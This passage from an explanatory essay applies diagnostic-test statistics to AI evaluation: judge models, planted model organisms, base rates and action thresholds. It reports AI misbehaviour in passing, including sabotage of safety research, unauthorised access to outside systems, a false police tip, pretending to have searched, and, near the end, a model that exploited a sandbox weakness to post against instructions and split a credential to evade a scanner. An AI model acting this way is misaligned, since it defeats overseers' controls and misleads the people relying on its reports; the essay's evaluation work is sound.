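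### Useless tests and wrong units

Some cut-off will always have the highest Youden's index, even if none of them works well. *Validation and limitations of the distress thermometer in identifying depression* (Chavda, Lawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the Distress Thermometer, a single question that asks patients to rate their distress from 0 to 10, with a longer depression questionnaire in 309 Nigerian patients with metastatic breast cancer. The index was highest, at 0.005, for a cut-off of 8, which identified one of the 49 patients with marked depressive symptoms (a sensitivity of 2%) and wrongly flagged four others. The second-highest value, 0.004, was for a cut-off of 1, which flagged 308 of the 309 patients. Because flagging almost nobody did about as well as flagging almost everybody, it is sensible to conclude that the test doesn't work for this purpose.

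The area under the curve was 0.414, which would mean that depressed patients tended to report less distress than the others. This may be partly a reporting error. The paper's table has 17 of the 49 depressed patients scoring 4 or more on the thermometer, while its text has 17 of the 49 scoring below 4, and scores on the thermometer and the depression questionnaire had a weak positive correlation overall. Chavda and colleagues mostly blame the comparison. The thermometer picks up all kinds of distress, including physical and practical problems, and they checked it against the questionnaire rather than an interview. The questionnaire includes bodily symptoms that advanced cancer can cause without any depression, so some of the diagnoses may be wrong, and any cut-off based on them would be less trustworthy as a result.

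Even a sound cut-off can be misapplied. Zung's depression scale gives a raw score from 20 to 80, which users multiply by 1.25 to get an index score from 25 to 100. Zung's cut-off was 50 on the index, equal to a raw score of 40. *Assigning Clinical Significance and Symptom Severity Using the Zung Scales* (Dunstan and Scott, 2018) reviewed 45 papers that had used a cut-off on this scale and found that 16 had applied the 50 to raw scores and another seven may have. *Screening for anxiety and depression* (Dunstan, Scott and Todd, 2017) found that this mistake reduced sensitivity to 56% in one Australian sample.

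In a later sample, the mistaken cut-off, a raw score of 50, appeared to perform better than a raw score of 40. Dunstan and Scott (2019), in *Clarification of the cut-off score for Zung's self-rating depression scale*, compared 57 people in treatment for depression with 172 members of the public. A raw score of 40 had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 57%, for an index of 0.55. A raw score of 50 had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 84%, for an index of 0.63, and Dunstan and Scott recommended adopting it.

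However, their samples left out the hard cases. Of 148 people in treatment, they kept only the 57 who also screened positive on a second questionnaire, and of 210 members of the public, they kept only the 172 who screened negative. They did this because some of the people in treatment had probably recovered, but removing the doubtful cases from both groups makes almost any test look more accurate.

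### Making a known bad model

No interview can establish whether a released model is deceptive or sycophantic, so AI evaluators use model organisms, which are models deliberately made to show a trait, as their known bad cases. They then check that each one scores higher on the test than the unmodified model. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way on ten quirks, including flattery, emotional bonding with users and deference to users' mistaken beliefs. For each quirk, they used the system prompt to instruct one copy of a Claude model to show it, and Bloom produced 50 transcripts with that copy and 50 with an unmodified one. They ran the comparison three times and hid the instruction from the model that conducted the conversations and from the judge.

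Bloom separated the two copies on nine of the ten quirks, with or without example transcripts. It failed on self-promotion, which was already common in the unmodified model. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and agreed with Bloom's scores, so the mistake was assuming that an ordinary model is a known good case. Clinical researchers can interview their comparison group to confirm that its members are well, but evaluators usually have to assume that the ordinary model doesn't have the trait.

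The gap between the copies also changed substantially when Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same but changed the model that conducted the conversations. For a quirk in which the tested model grows increasingly cheerful during a conversation, most conducting models produced a gap of about six points on the 10-point scale, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one. An evaluator who switches conducting models after validating a test would need to validate it again.

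Telling a model apart from its own unmodified copy is also easier than setting an action threshold, which has to differ from trait to trait. On emotional bonding, Bloom's meta-judge found concerning behaviour in 40% of an unmodified model's transcripts, while only 24% of transcripts scored high for the copy told to suppress its worries about AI safety. But this experiment has only one good model and one bad model per trait, so every threshold between their two rates has a perfect Youden's index of 1, and the data can't be used to choose among them.

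Pooling the quirks doesn't help much. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Levis and colleagues' samples of 100 people also included roughly ten people with depression each, and the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 across those samples. The case for the transcript cut-off is stronger, because evaluators can easily generate new transcripts and test it again. Gupta and colleagues also used the same cut-off of 7 for all ten quirks, which avoids the error of choosing whichever cut-off makes the results look best for each quirk.

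### Checking the judge before using it

Known cases can also show whether a test is fit to use at all. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a condition that keeps gibberish from counting as harmful. Nadaf put the judge through three checks:

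1. **Reference answers.** The judge gave a known misaligned answer 0 for alignment and a known good answer 95.
2. **A known bad model.** The judge had to find at least 15% of a published model organism's answers misaligned, or Nadaf would have stopped before spending money on training. It found 24%.
3. **The untouched model.** The judge scored 400 answers from the model before any harmful training and found none misaligned. Their average alignment score was 94.3.

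If those 400 answers were independent, the true false alarm rate would probably be below 0.75%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. But they were repeated answers to only eight questions, so they carry less information than answers to 400 different questions would. More reassuringly, Nadaf reports that the untouched model's rate was also zero on the study's other question sets.

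The same judge did badly on a finer distinction. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the same code presented as teaching material mostly did not. Nadaf's judge gave the reverse order, rating 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The position of the cut-off added to the problem. For one known bad model, more than four-fifths of the alignment scores were either 20, which counts as misaligned, or 30, which doesn't. Nadaf concluded that the judge could do little more than tell models with bad training from models with harmless training, and relied mainly on a different measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to harmful and harmless answers.

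Zung's problem with units also occurs here. One set of 700 answers in Nadaf's study gives a misalignment rate of either 45.4% or 58.3%, depending on whether answers on certain excluded subjects count and whether the average is over questions or over answers. A developer who took an action threshold from a study that counts one way and applied it to results counted the other way would repeat the mistake in those 16 papers.

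### Whether planted traits are too easy to catch

Model organisms are useful only if a planted trait resembles one that arises by accident, and the planted trait may be much cruder. A model instructed to flatter people may do so at every opportunity, while a model that picked up the habit in training may do it only when a user seems fragile. A test calibrated on the first model could miss the second, and evaluators would then overestimate the test's sensitivity.

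Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that studies which recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately tend to get "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies in which this design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A threefold inflation would make a test with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity appear to have 90% for each.

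The bias isn't inevitable. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, dropped four studies that had enrolled controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, not materially different from the full set. This should reassure AI evaluators only modestly, because the excluded studies had controls who were too healthy, whereas the worry about model organisms is mainly that the bad cases are too obvious.

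Two features of the Bloom experiment probably made the quirky models easier to distinguish from the ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues used the same written description to instruct the quirky model and to generate the test, so the test targeted exactly the version of the trait that they had given the model. They also normally used Claude Sonnet 4 as the ordinary model, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 when they knew that Sonnet 4 already had the quirk. The switch makes sense for checking whether Bloom can detect a difference, but it removes some of the overlap between good and bad models that a developer would face in practice, much as Dunstan and Scott's selection removed doubtful patients.

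Some evidence suggests that Bloom works on traits that nobody planted. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But agreement was strongest for the lowest and highest scores, so the result is less reassuring about borderline transcripts. They had also refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. In a separate test, Bloom ranked four ordinary Claude models for self-preferential bias in much the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation had. This is better evidence on the main worry because the differences between those models were natural, but it isn't fully independent because Bloom worked from example transcripts that mirrored the earlier evaluation.

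Crude cases are still useful for ruling tests out. If a test can't detect a model instructed to flatter, a low flattery score on a new model means very little. Nadaf used the 15% requirement this way, as a condition for going ahead. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, and evaluators shouldn't report a test's success rate on planted traits as its sensitivity to natural ones.

Evaluators could learn more by planting the same trait at several strengths, which doctors can't do with a disease. Nadaf came close to this by adding a pattern associated with reckless characters to the untouched model's internal activity. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the pattern, up to 45.4%. At the next strength tested, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, so the method breaks down at high strengths, but the mild end of the range matters more for a cut-off. A developer could make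 a series of models from barely to severely sycophantic, ask people which ones they would release, and report the weakest version that the test reliably detects. A mild planted trait might differ in kind from a natural one, but the developer would at least know how mild a fault the test can detect.

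## How base rates change the meaning of a high score

When a problem is rare, even a good test can raise more false alarms than true ones, because positive predictive value depends on the base rate.

### From a flag to a probability

The K10 is a ten-question distress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. *The psychometric properties of the 10-item Kessler Psychological Distress Scale (K10)* (Sampasa-Kanyinga, Zamorski and Colman, 2018) compared it with diagnostic interviews in a survey of 6,700 Canadian military personnel. About 7% had depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, generalised anxiety or panic disorder in the past month. A cut-off of 10 had the highest Youden's index, with a sensitivity of 0.869 and a specificity of 0.824.

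In a group of 1,000 such people, about 70 have a disorder and 930 don't. The K10 catches 61 of the 70 and wrongly flags 164 of the 930. That makes 225 flags, or 22.5% of the group, and about 73% of them are false alarms. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

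The numerator is the share of the whole group who have a disorder and get a flag, here 0.869 × 0.07, or 0.061. The denominator adds the share who get a flag without having a disorder, here 0.176 × 0.93, or 0.164, for a total of 0.225. Dividing 0.061 by 0.225 gives a positive predictive value of 27%. With the same cut-off, that value would be 83% if half the group had a disorder and below 5% if only 1% did.

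### When ignoring the test makes fewer mistakes

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. The K10 fails this standard at a cut-off of 10. A clinician who ignored the questionnaire and declared all 1,000 people well would be wrong about 70 of them. A clinician who relied on it would miss nine people with a disorder and wrongly diagnose 164 others, making 173 mistakes, more than twice as many. The K10 is still clearly a valid test, since the area under its curve is 0.915.

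Compared with declaring everyone well, a test removes one error for each true case it catches and adds one for each false alarm. It therefore reduces total errors only when true positives outnumber false positives, which means a positive predictive value above 50%. The K10 first exceeds 50% at a cut-off of 16. Its share of correct classifications peaks at 94.2%, at cut-offs of 21 and 22, compared with 93% for declaring everyone well. A cut-off of 22 misses about two-thirds of the people with a disorder.

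The same thing happens when nearly everyone has the condition. *Predictive validities* (2009) uses admissions tests to show that as the share of suitable applicants approaches 100%, it eventually exceeds the share of decisions that any fallible test can get right. A college would then make fewer mistakes by admitting everyone than by using the test.

This argument assumes that a missed disorder and an unnecessary interview are equally bad, which few clinicians would accept. It doesn't show that the military should stop using the K10. A cut-off of 10 may be sensible for deciding whom to interview, since a second assessment can remove most of the false alarms, but it would be a bad basis for prescribing drugs. Similarly, a developer could reasonably read every transcript that a judge model flags, but shouldn't retrain a model because of a flag that is probably false.

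Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers "virtually never reported" base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether a test was worth using. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive value. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons still neglected base rates to some extent when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, the patient had a 5% chance of a wrist fracture before a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A positive scan raises that chance to only about 15%.

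### Rare behaviour in transcripts

Judge models are often more accurate than the K10, but the behaviours they look for can be far rarer than mental illness. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain the behaviour, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

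These error rates are realistic. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against human labels on 320 outputs. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989, and 93% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 47 of the 320 outputs (15%) were true cases. If the behaviour occurred in only 1 of 1,000 outputs, about 7% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

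Even that 7% is uncertain, because the published specificity is based on three false alarms among 273 harmless outputs. That result is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 96.8% to 99.8%, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 3% to 27%. A few hundred labelled transcripts are enough to show that a judge is good, but too few to show how it will perform on rare behaviour.

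Human readers have the same difficulty. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited 55 research assignments that an AI had sabotaged and 49 that it hadn't. They put the probability of sabotage at 50% or higher for 30 of the sabotaged assignments and 17 of the others. If those ratings count as flags, 64% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged, 1.6% of the flags would be correct. In 10,000 assignments, the auditors would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag about 3,435. This assumes that they would flag at the same rates when sabotage was rare, but they might well become less suspicious.

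### Correcting the judge's rate

False alarms also inflate the measured rate of the behaviour. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, the judge would report a rate of 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. The observed rate of flags is the sum of two parts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

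Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the K10, this is (0.225 + 0.824 − 1) ÷ (0.869 + 0.824 − 1), or 0.049 ÷ 0.693, which is 7.1%. It matches the rate from the interviews, apart from rounding, because the error rates came from the same people. The correction is more useful in a group that nobody has interviewed, but the evaluator then has to take the error rates from elsewhere. Sampasa-Kanyinga and colleagues cite a survey in which 37.9% of the general Canadian population scored 9 or higher. The corrected rate is 23% with the error rates from their own military sample at that cut-off, but 47% with those from an Australian military study, which found a much lower sensitivity. The reported prevalence of mood and anxiety disorders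 was 15.4%, though the surveys may not have counted the same disorders.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to judge models. The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the labelled sample. They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, which would report a true rate of 5% as 33%. Ordinary confidence intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

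The labelled sample can have a different base rate from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore fill the sample with planted bad cases and still correct the results of a test in which bad cases are rare. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for dividing the labelling between harmful and harmless transcripts. For the behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, the formula gives about 29 harmless transcripts for every harmful one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity.

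But a judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a Youden's index of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's index, so when the index is close to zero, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large mistake in the result. In the worst case, using one set of error rates for both models reversed the comparison, with no sign of the problem in the confidence interval. In Fiedler's simulations, when the gap between the two models was large enough, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting at all.

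Lee and colleagues and Fiedler don't really contradict each other, because the correction still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, but not when it becomes easier or harder to recognise. A new model that flatters more subtly than its predecessor changes both. Developers should therefore label some transcripts from every model they compare. This costs more, but it shows whether the judge's errors are stable across models.

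*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the permitted scope of a task, counts the violations that software can verify, then adds the judge's flags on the remaining runs. Because the judge flags too many runs, *ScopeBench* also gives a corrected figure. Suppose software confirms violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, for a total of 28%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the corrected total is 21%. *ScopeBench* uses the corrected figure to check the main result, not to replace it, which seems wise when the error rates come from a small pilot.

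### When a small rate may be all error

A judge with a specificity of 0.99 will flag about 1% of transcripts from a model that never misbehaves, so a measured rate of 1% from that judge is no evidence of a problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for these false positives. Its judge, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not, and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in its labelled sample. Whenever the judge matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected estimate was zero.

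This floor is uncertain. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the judge flags 1.09% of transcripts. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 0.985 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate is zero. If they believe it is 0.995, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 labelled harmless transcripts.

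The labels may also be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and checked whether a judge caught the answers that repeated them. It then reviewed 25 flagged answers that looked like false alarms because they had avoided the planted claim. None was a false alarm, and 22 contained another error that the judge had correctly identified. A judge that looks for deception could likewise appear to raise false alarms when it finds deception that the labellers didn't have in mind. An evaluator who counted these as errors would underestimate the judge's specificity and then subtract real misbehaviour from the measured rate.

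These problems matter when a developer writes an action threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rate:

limit on the judge's rate = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × limit on the true rate

When a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, it flags about 1% of transcripts from a model that never shows the behaviour. A limit of 5% on the true rate becomes a limit of 5.45% on the judge's rate, which is easy to distinguish from 1%. A limit of 0.1% becomes 1.089%. Reliably telling a model that shows the behaviour 0.1% of the time from one that never does would take around 50,000 transcripts, even if the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly. For behaviour this rare, people will have to read the flagged transcripts.

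### What zero bad transcripts can rule out

A result of zero also doesn't rule out the behaviour. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent transcripts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the largest true rate compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Nadaf's judge flagged none of 400 answers from an untouched model, which gives the limit of 3/400, or 0.75%.

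| Transcripts with no bad case | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% rate of delusional sycophancy in 300 conversations, so its true rate in conversations of that kind could be as high as 1%. A judge's false alarm rate is uncertain for the same reason. In the sabotage study, auditors put the probability of sabotage at 90% or more for two of the 55 sabotaged assignments and none of the 49 harmless ones. Zero false alarms out of 49 is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 6%. At that rate, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, fewer than one in 100 such ratings would be correct.

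The limit of 3/n also assumes that the judge catches every case. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to divide the limit by the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions for customers and found that they caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. With a sensitivity of 0.2, no flags in 300 transcripts would allow a true rate of up to 5%. In part of that study's data, the judge flagged nothing, and the paper points out that no correction can then recover the true rate. The evaluator can still give an upper limit, but only if the judge's sensitivity on those transcripts is at least as high as the evaluator assumes.

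### The base rate among models

Evaluators can estimate the base rate of a behaviour among transcripts by collecting more transcripts. Nobody knows what share of models have a serious hidden problem, such as a tendency to deceive their developers only in rare circumstances. This share is harder to estimate because there are few models, their developers train them differently, and a model that passed every test may still have the problem. Even if 20 released models were all sound, the upper limit of 3/n would still allow a base rate of 15%.

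Stress tests make bad behaviour more common in transcripts, but they don't change how many models have a hidden problem. If the added pressure raises the rate of bad behaviour from 0.1% to 6%, the share of the judge's flags that are real rises from 8% to 85%. If the pressure is strong enough that sound models also behave badly, the stress test's specificity for models falls, and failing it becomes weaker evidence of a hidden problem.

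One response is to calculate the result for a range of assumed base rates, or priors. Suppose an action threshold catches 90% of models with a serious problem and correctly passes 95% of the others. No one has shown that a test of a natural trait can be this accurate.

| Assumed share of models with the problem | Chance of the problem after failing | Chance of the problem after passing |
|---|---|---|
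| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Two engineers who agree about the test can reasonably read the same failure as a probable false alarm or as near proof, because, as the table shows, they assume different base rates. They don't have to agree on an exact figure. A failed test makes the problem more likely than not whenever the assumed base rate is above about 5%, so they only have to decide whether it is higher than that. The base rate can also differ from model to model. If a model's predecessor had the problem and the training method hasn't changed, 20% may be more sensible than 1%. Assuming a base rate of exactly zero is never sensible, since no test result could change it.

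Evaluators can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a result occurs in models with the problem than in models without it. In this example, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Readers multiply their own prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Likelihood ratios can also preserve some of the detail in a graded score. On the K10, a score of 10 or more has a ratio of 4.9, and a score of 22 or more has a ratio of 31.6.

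*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity don't inform clinical decisions, because they take the illness as known. The objection also applies to likelihood ratios, which combine the same two numbers. Someone who reads that a failure is 18 times more common in bad models may conclude that a model that fails is almost certainly bad. Likelihood ratios are therefore best published beside a table of priors. They can also seem more precise than they are. A trial with no false alarms on 20 sound models couldn't rule out a specificity of 85% instead of 95%, which would lower the ratio from 18 to 6.

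Developers can also sample conversations from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (deliberate attempts to find bad behaviour) as separate kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Sampling from use is the only direct way to learn how often a behaviour reaches users. In 10,000 conversations with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge with 0.90 sensitivity and 0.99 specificity would flag about nine real cases and 100 false ones. One person could read the flagged conversations in a few days. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, finding nine real cases would require about a million conversations and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Developers can't sample real use of a model that nobody has used yet, so the evidence has to come from an earlier model, a limited release or a simulation.

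Data from real use can give a base rate for one model's transcripts. To estimate how common serious problems are across models, developers would have to follow many models after release and count both those that turned out to have a serious problem and those that didn't. They now publish some of the bad cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Readers can't calculate a base rate from these reports without knowing how many models OpenAI examined and how thoroughly it looked, so developers who publish such reports should also publish that information.

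## Cut-offs based on harm in use

A correct flag can still concern something that hardly matters. Clinicians can avoid this by basing the cut-off on consequences, either trouble in daily life or the risk of a later event such as a stroke.

### Where daily life suffers

For most disorders, the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, requires that symptoms cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" at work, in social life or in some other important area. Someone who is terrified of snakes but lives in a city and never sees one may have the symptoms of a phobia without qualifying for the diagnosis. The manual gives no number for "clinically significant", so each clinician has to judge it.

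Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, argued in 1992 that a condition is a disorder only if it does harm and some mental mechanism is failing to do what evolution shaped it to do. He called this "harmful dysfunction". Ordinary grief can stop a person working for weeks, but Wakefield wouldn't call it a disorder, because nothing has malfunctioned. A malfunction that does no harm isn't a disorder on his account either. The model that defended inanimate objects would be an example.

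The distinction is useful for AI because its two halves call for different repairs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, which would mainly call for better isolation of the tests. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. That calls for changes to training, although the damage was the same under either explanation.

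Clinicians grade the severity of personality disorder by its consequences. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, replaced the old types, such as narcissistic and avoidant, with three levels of disorder (mild, moderate and severe) and a milder "personality difficulty" that doesn't count as a disorder. The clinician considers how badly the person's sense of self and relationships are impaired, how many areas of life are affected, and whether anyone is at risk of harm. An alternative model in the DSM scores impairment from 0 to 4 and requires at least 2 for a diagnosis.

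Evaluators could write score bands for AI agents in the same way. The lowest band might be for extra work that a user can ignore, the next for changes that the user has to undo, and the highest for losses that nobody can undo. A high score would then mean roughly the same level of harm for every trait. The DSM's own severity labels don't mean the same thing across disorders. *Integrating dimensional assessment and categorical diagnosis in DSM-5* (LeBeau, Bögels and colleagues, 2015) explains that severity depends on the number of symptoms for substance use disorders (two or three is mild, six or more is severe), but on how much support the person needs for autism.

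LeBeau and colleagues describe a separate questionnaire, the WHODAS 2.0, whose 36 questions measure disability over the past 30 days without reference to any diagnosis. A developer could likewise count reversed payments, restored files and complaints, whatever trait caused them, and look for the trait score at which they become more common. But these counts would also depend on the safeguards around the model, so a model that looks harmless because its filter works can cause visible harm when someone runs it without one. Anthropic estimated that the filter in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in one of the incidents, but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in another.

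### Where the risk of a later event is too high

High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a cut-off based on impairment would trigger treatment much too late. Doctors treat it because it makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, and the blood pressure at which they prescribe drugs depends partly on the patient's existing risk of those events.

The 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology defines hypertension as a blood pressure reading of 130/80 or higher, a lower limit than the 140/90 that many European doctors use. Under the guideline, doctors should prescribe drugs to everyone at 140/90 or higher. Between the two limits, they should prescribe drugs straight away if the patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5%. Patients with a lower risk usually first get three to six months to lower their blood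 pressure through diet, exercise and other changes. A healthy 40-year-old and a 68-year-old smoker can therefore get different advice for the same reading of 134/82.

A risk of 7.5% means that about 75 in 1,000 similar people would have a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure within ten years. The figure can be interpreted only with the calculator that produces it. The 2017 guideline used a cut-off of 10% with an older calculator, which tended to overestimate risk.

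For AI, such a rule might require extra safeguards whenever the chance of a serious incident in the first year after release exceeds 1%. Nobody can yet calculate that chance the way doctors calculate the risk of a stroke. Researchers built the American calculator from the records of millions of people, many of whom later fell ill, and there are far too few AI models and recorded incidents to build a similar equation. But developers can split the risk into parts and estimate each one.

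### Frequency, severity and exposure

The expected harm depends on how often a behaviour occurs, how much use the model gets, and how much damage each occurrence does:

serious harms per day = tasks per day × rate of the behaviour × chance that one occurrence causes serious harm

If a model makes up a missing detail in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and handles ten million tasks a day, it does this 1,000 times a day. Someone using a chat assistant reads the invented detail and may notice that it's made up or never rely on it. An agent with access to the user's accounts may put the same detail on a payment form and submit it. The severity figures below are assumptions.

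| | Chat assistant | Agent with account access |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an event causes serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Serious harms per day | 1 | 100 |
| Rate of the behaviour that would keep serious harms to one a day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The trait score is the same in both columns, but a developer who tolerates one serious harm a day could release the chat assistant and would have to make the agent a hundred times more reliable. By the 3/n rule, showing that each system met its standard would take 30,000 transcripts without a case for the chat assistant and three million for the agent.

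One case shows how much a model's access matters. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. If the model had invented the tip in a chat window, it would have been a piece of fiction. Police responded that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

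The measured rate and the cut-off also need to use the same unit, because agents take many actions per task. If an agent oversteps in 1 of every 10,000 actions and a task takes 300 actions, it will overstep in about 3% of tasks. A developer who compared the per-action rate with a per-task cut-off would understate the problem by a factor of about 300.

Exposure is the easiest of the three to change. At 10,000 tasks a day, the same agent would cause one event a day instead of 1,000, which is a good reason to start with a small release. But the formula treats a thousand small losses as interchangeable with one enormous one, so developers should set a separate limit for events so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

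### Whether test scores predict behaviour in use

All of these calculations use the rate of a behaviour in ordinary use, but evaluators usually measure its rate in a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on the gap between the two. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

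They also made forecasts from a more traditional test, a set of prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, forecasts from the traditional test were correct about whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. Forecasts from the simulated conversations were correct in 12. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the result is evidence against treating a score on deliberately difficult prompts as a forecast.

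The simulation did less well when compared with a much simpler method, which was to assume that each behaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Its advantage was mainly on the 11 behaviours that had changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. It was closer for 8 of them.

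The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that means 3,520 cases instead of 170. If the action threshold had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed easily before release, then produced more than three times the threshold rate in use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, so a developer who relies on them should set the threshold well below the rate that would be intolerable. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5-fold.

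The study's good results have two limits. First, the same grader made the forecast and measured the outcome, so if it consistently missed some kind of deception, both rates would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate. Second, the researchers counted misbehaviour but did not measure its effects on users, so developers would need another way to estimate severity even if the forecasts were perfect.

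Agents that work for hours are harder to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways that had not appeared in existing tests. It was told to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the project's own rules called for posting on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A judge that scored each action separately could easily have missed this.

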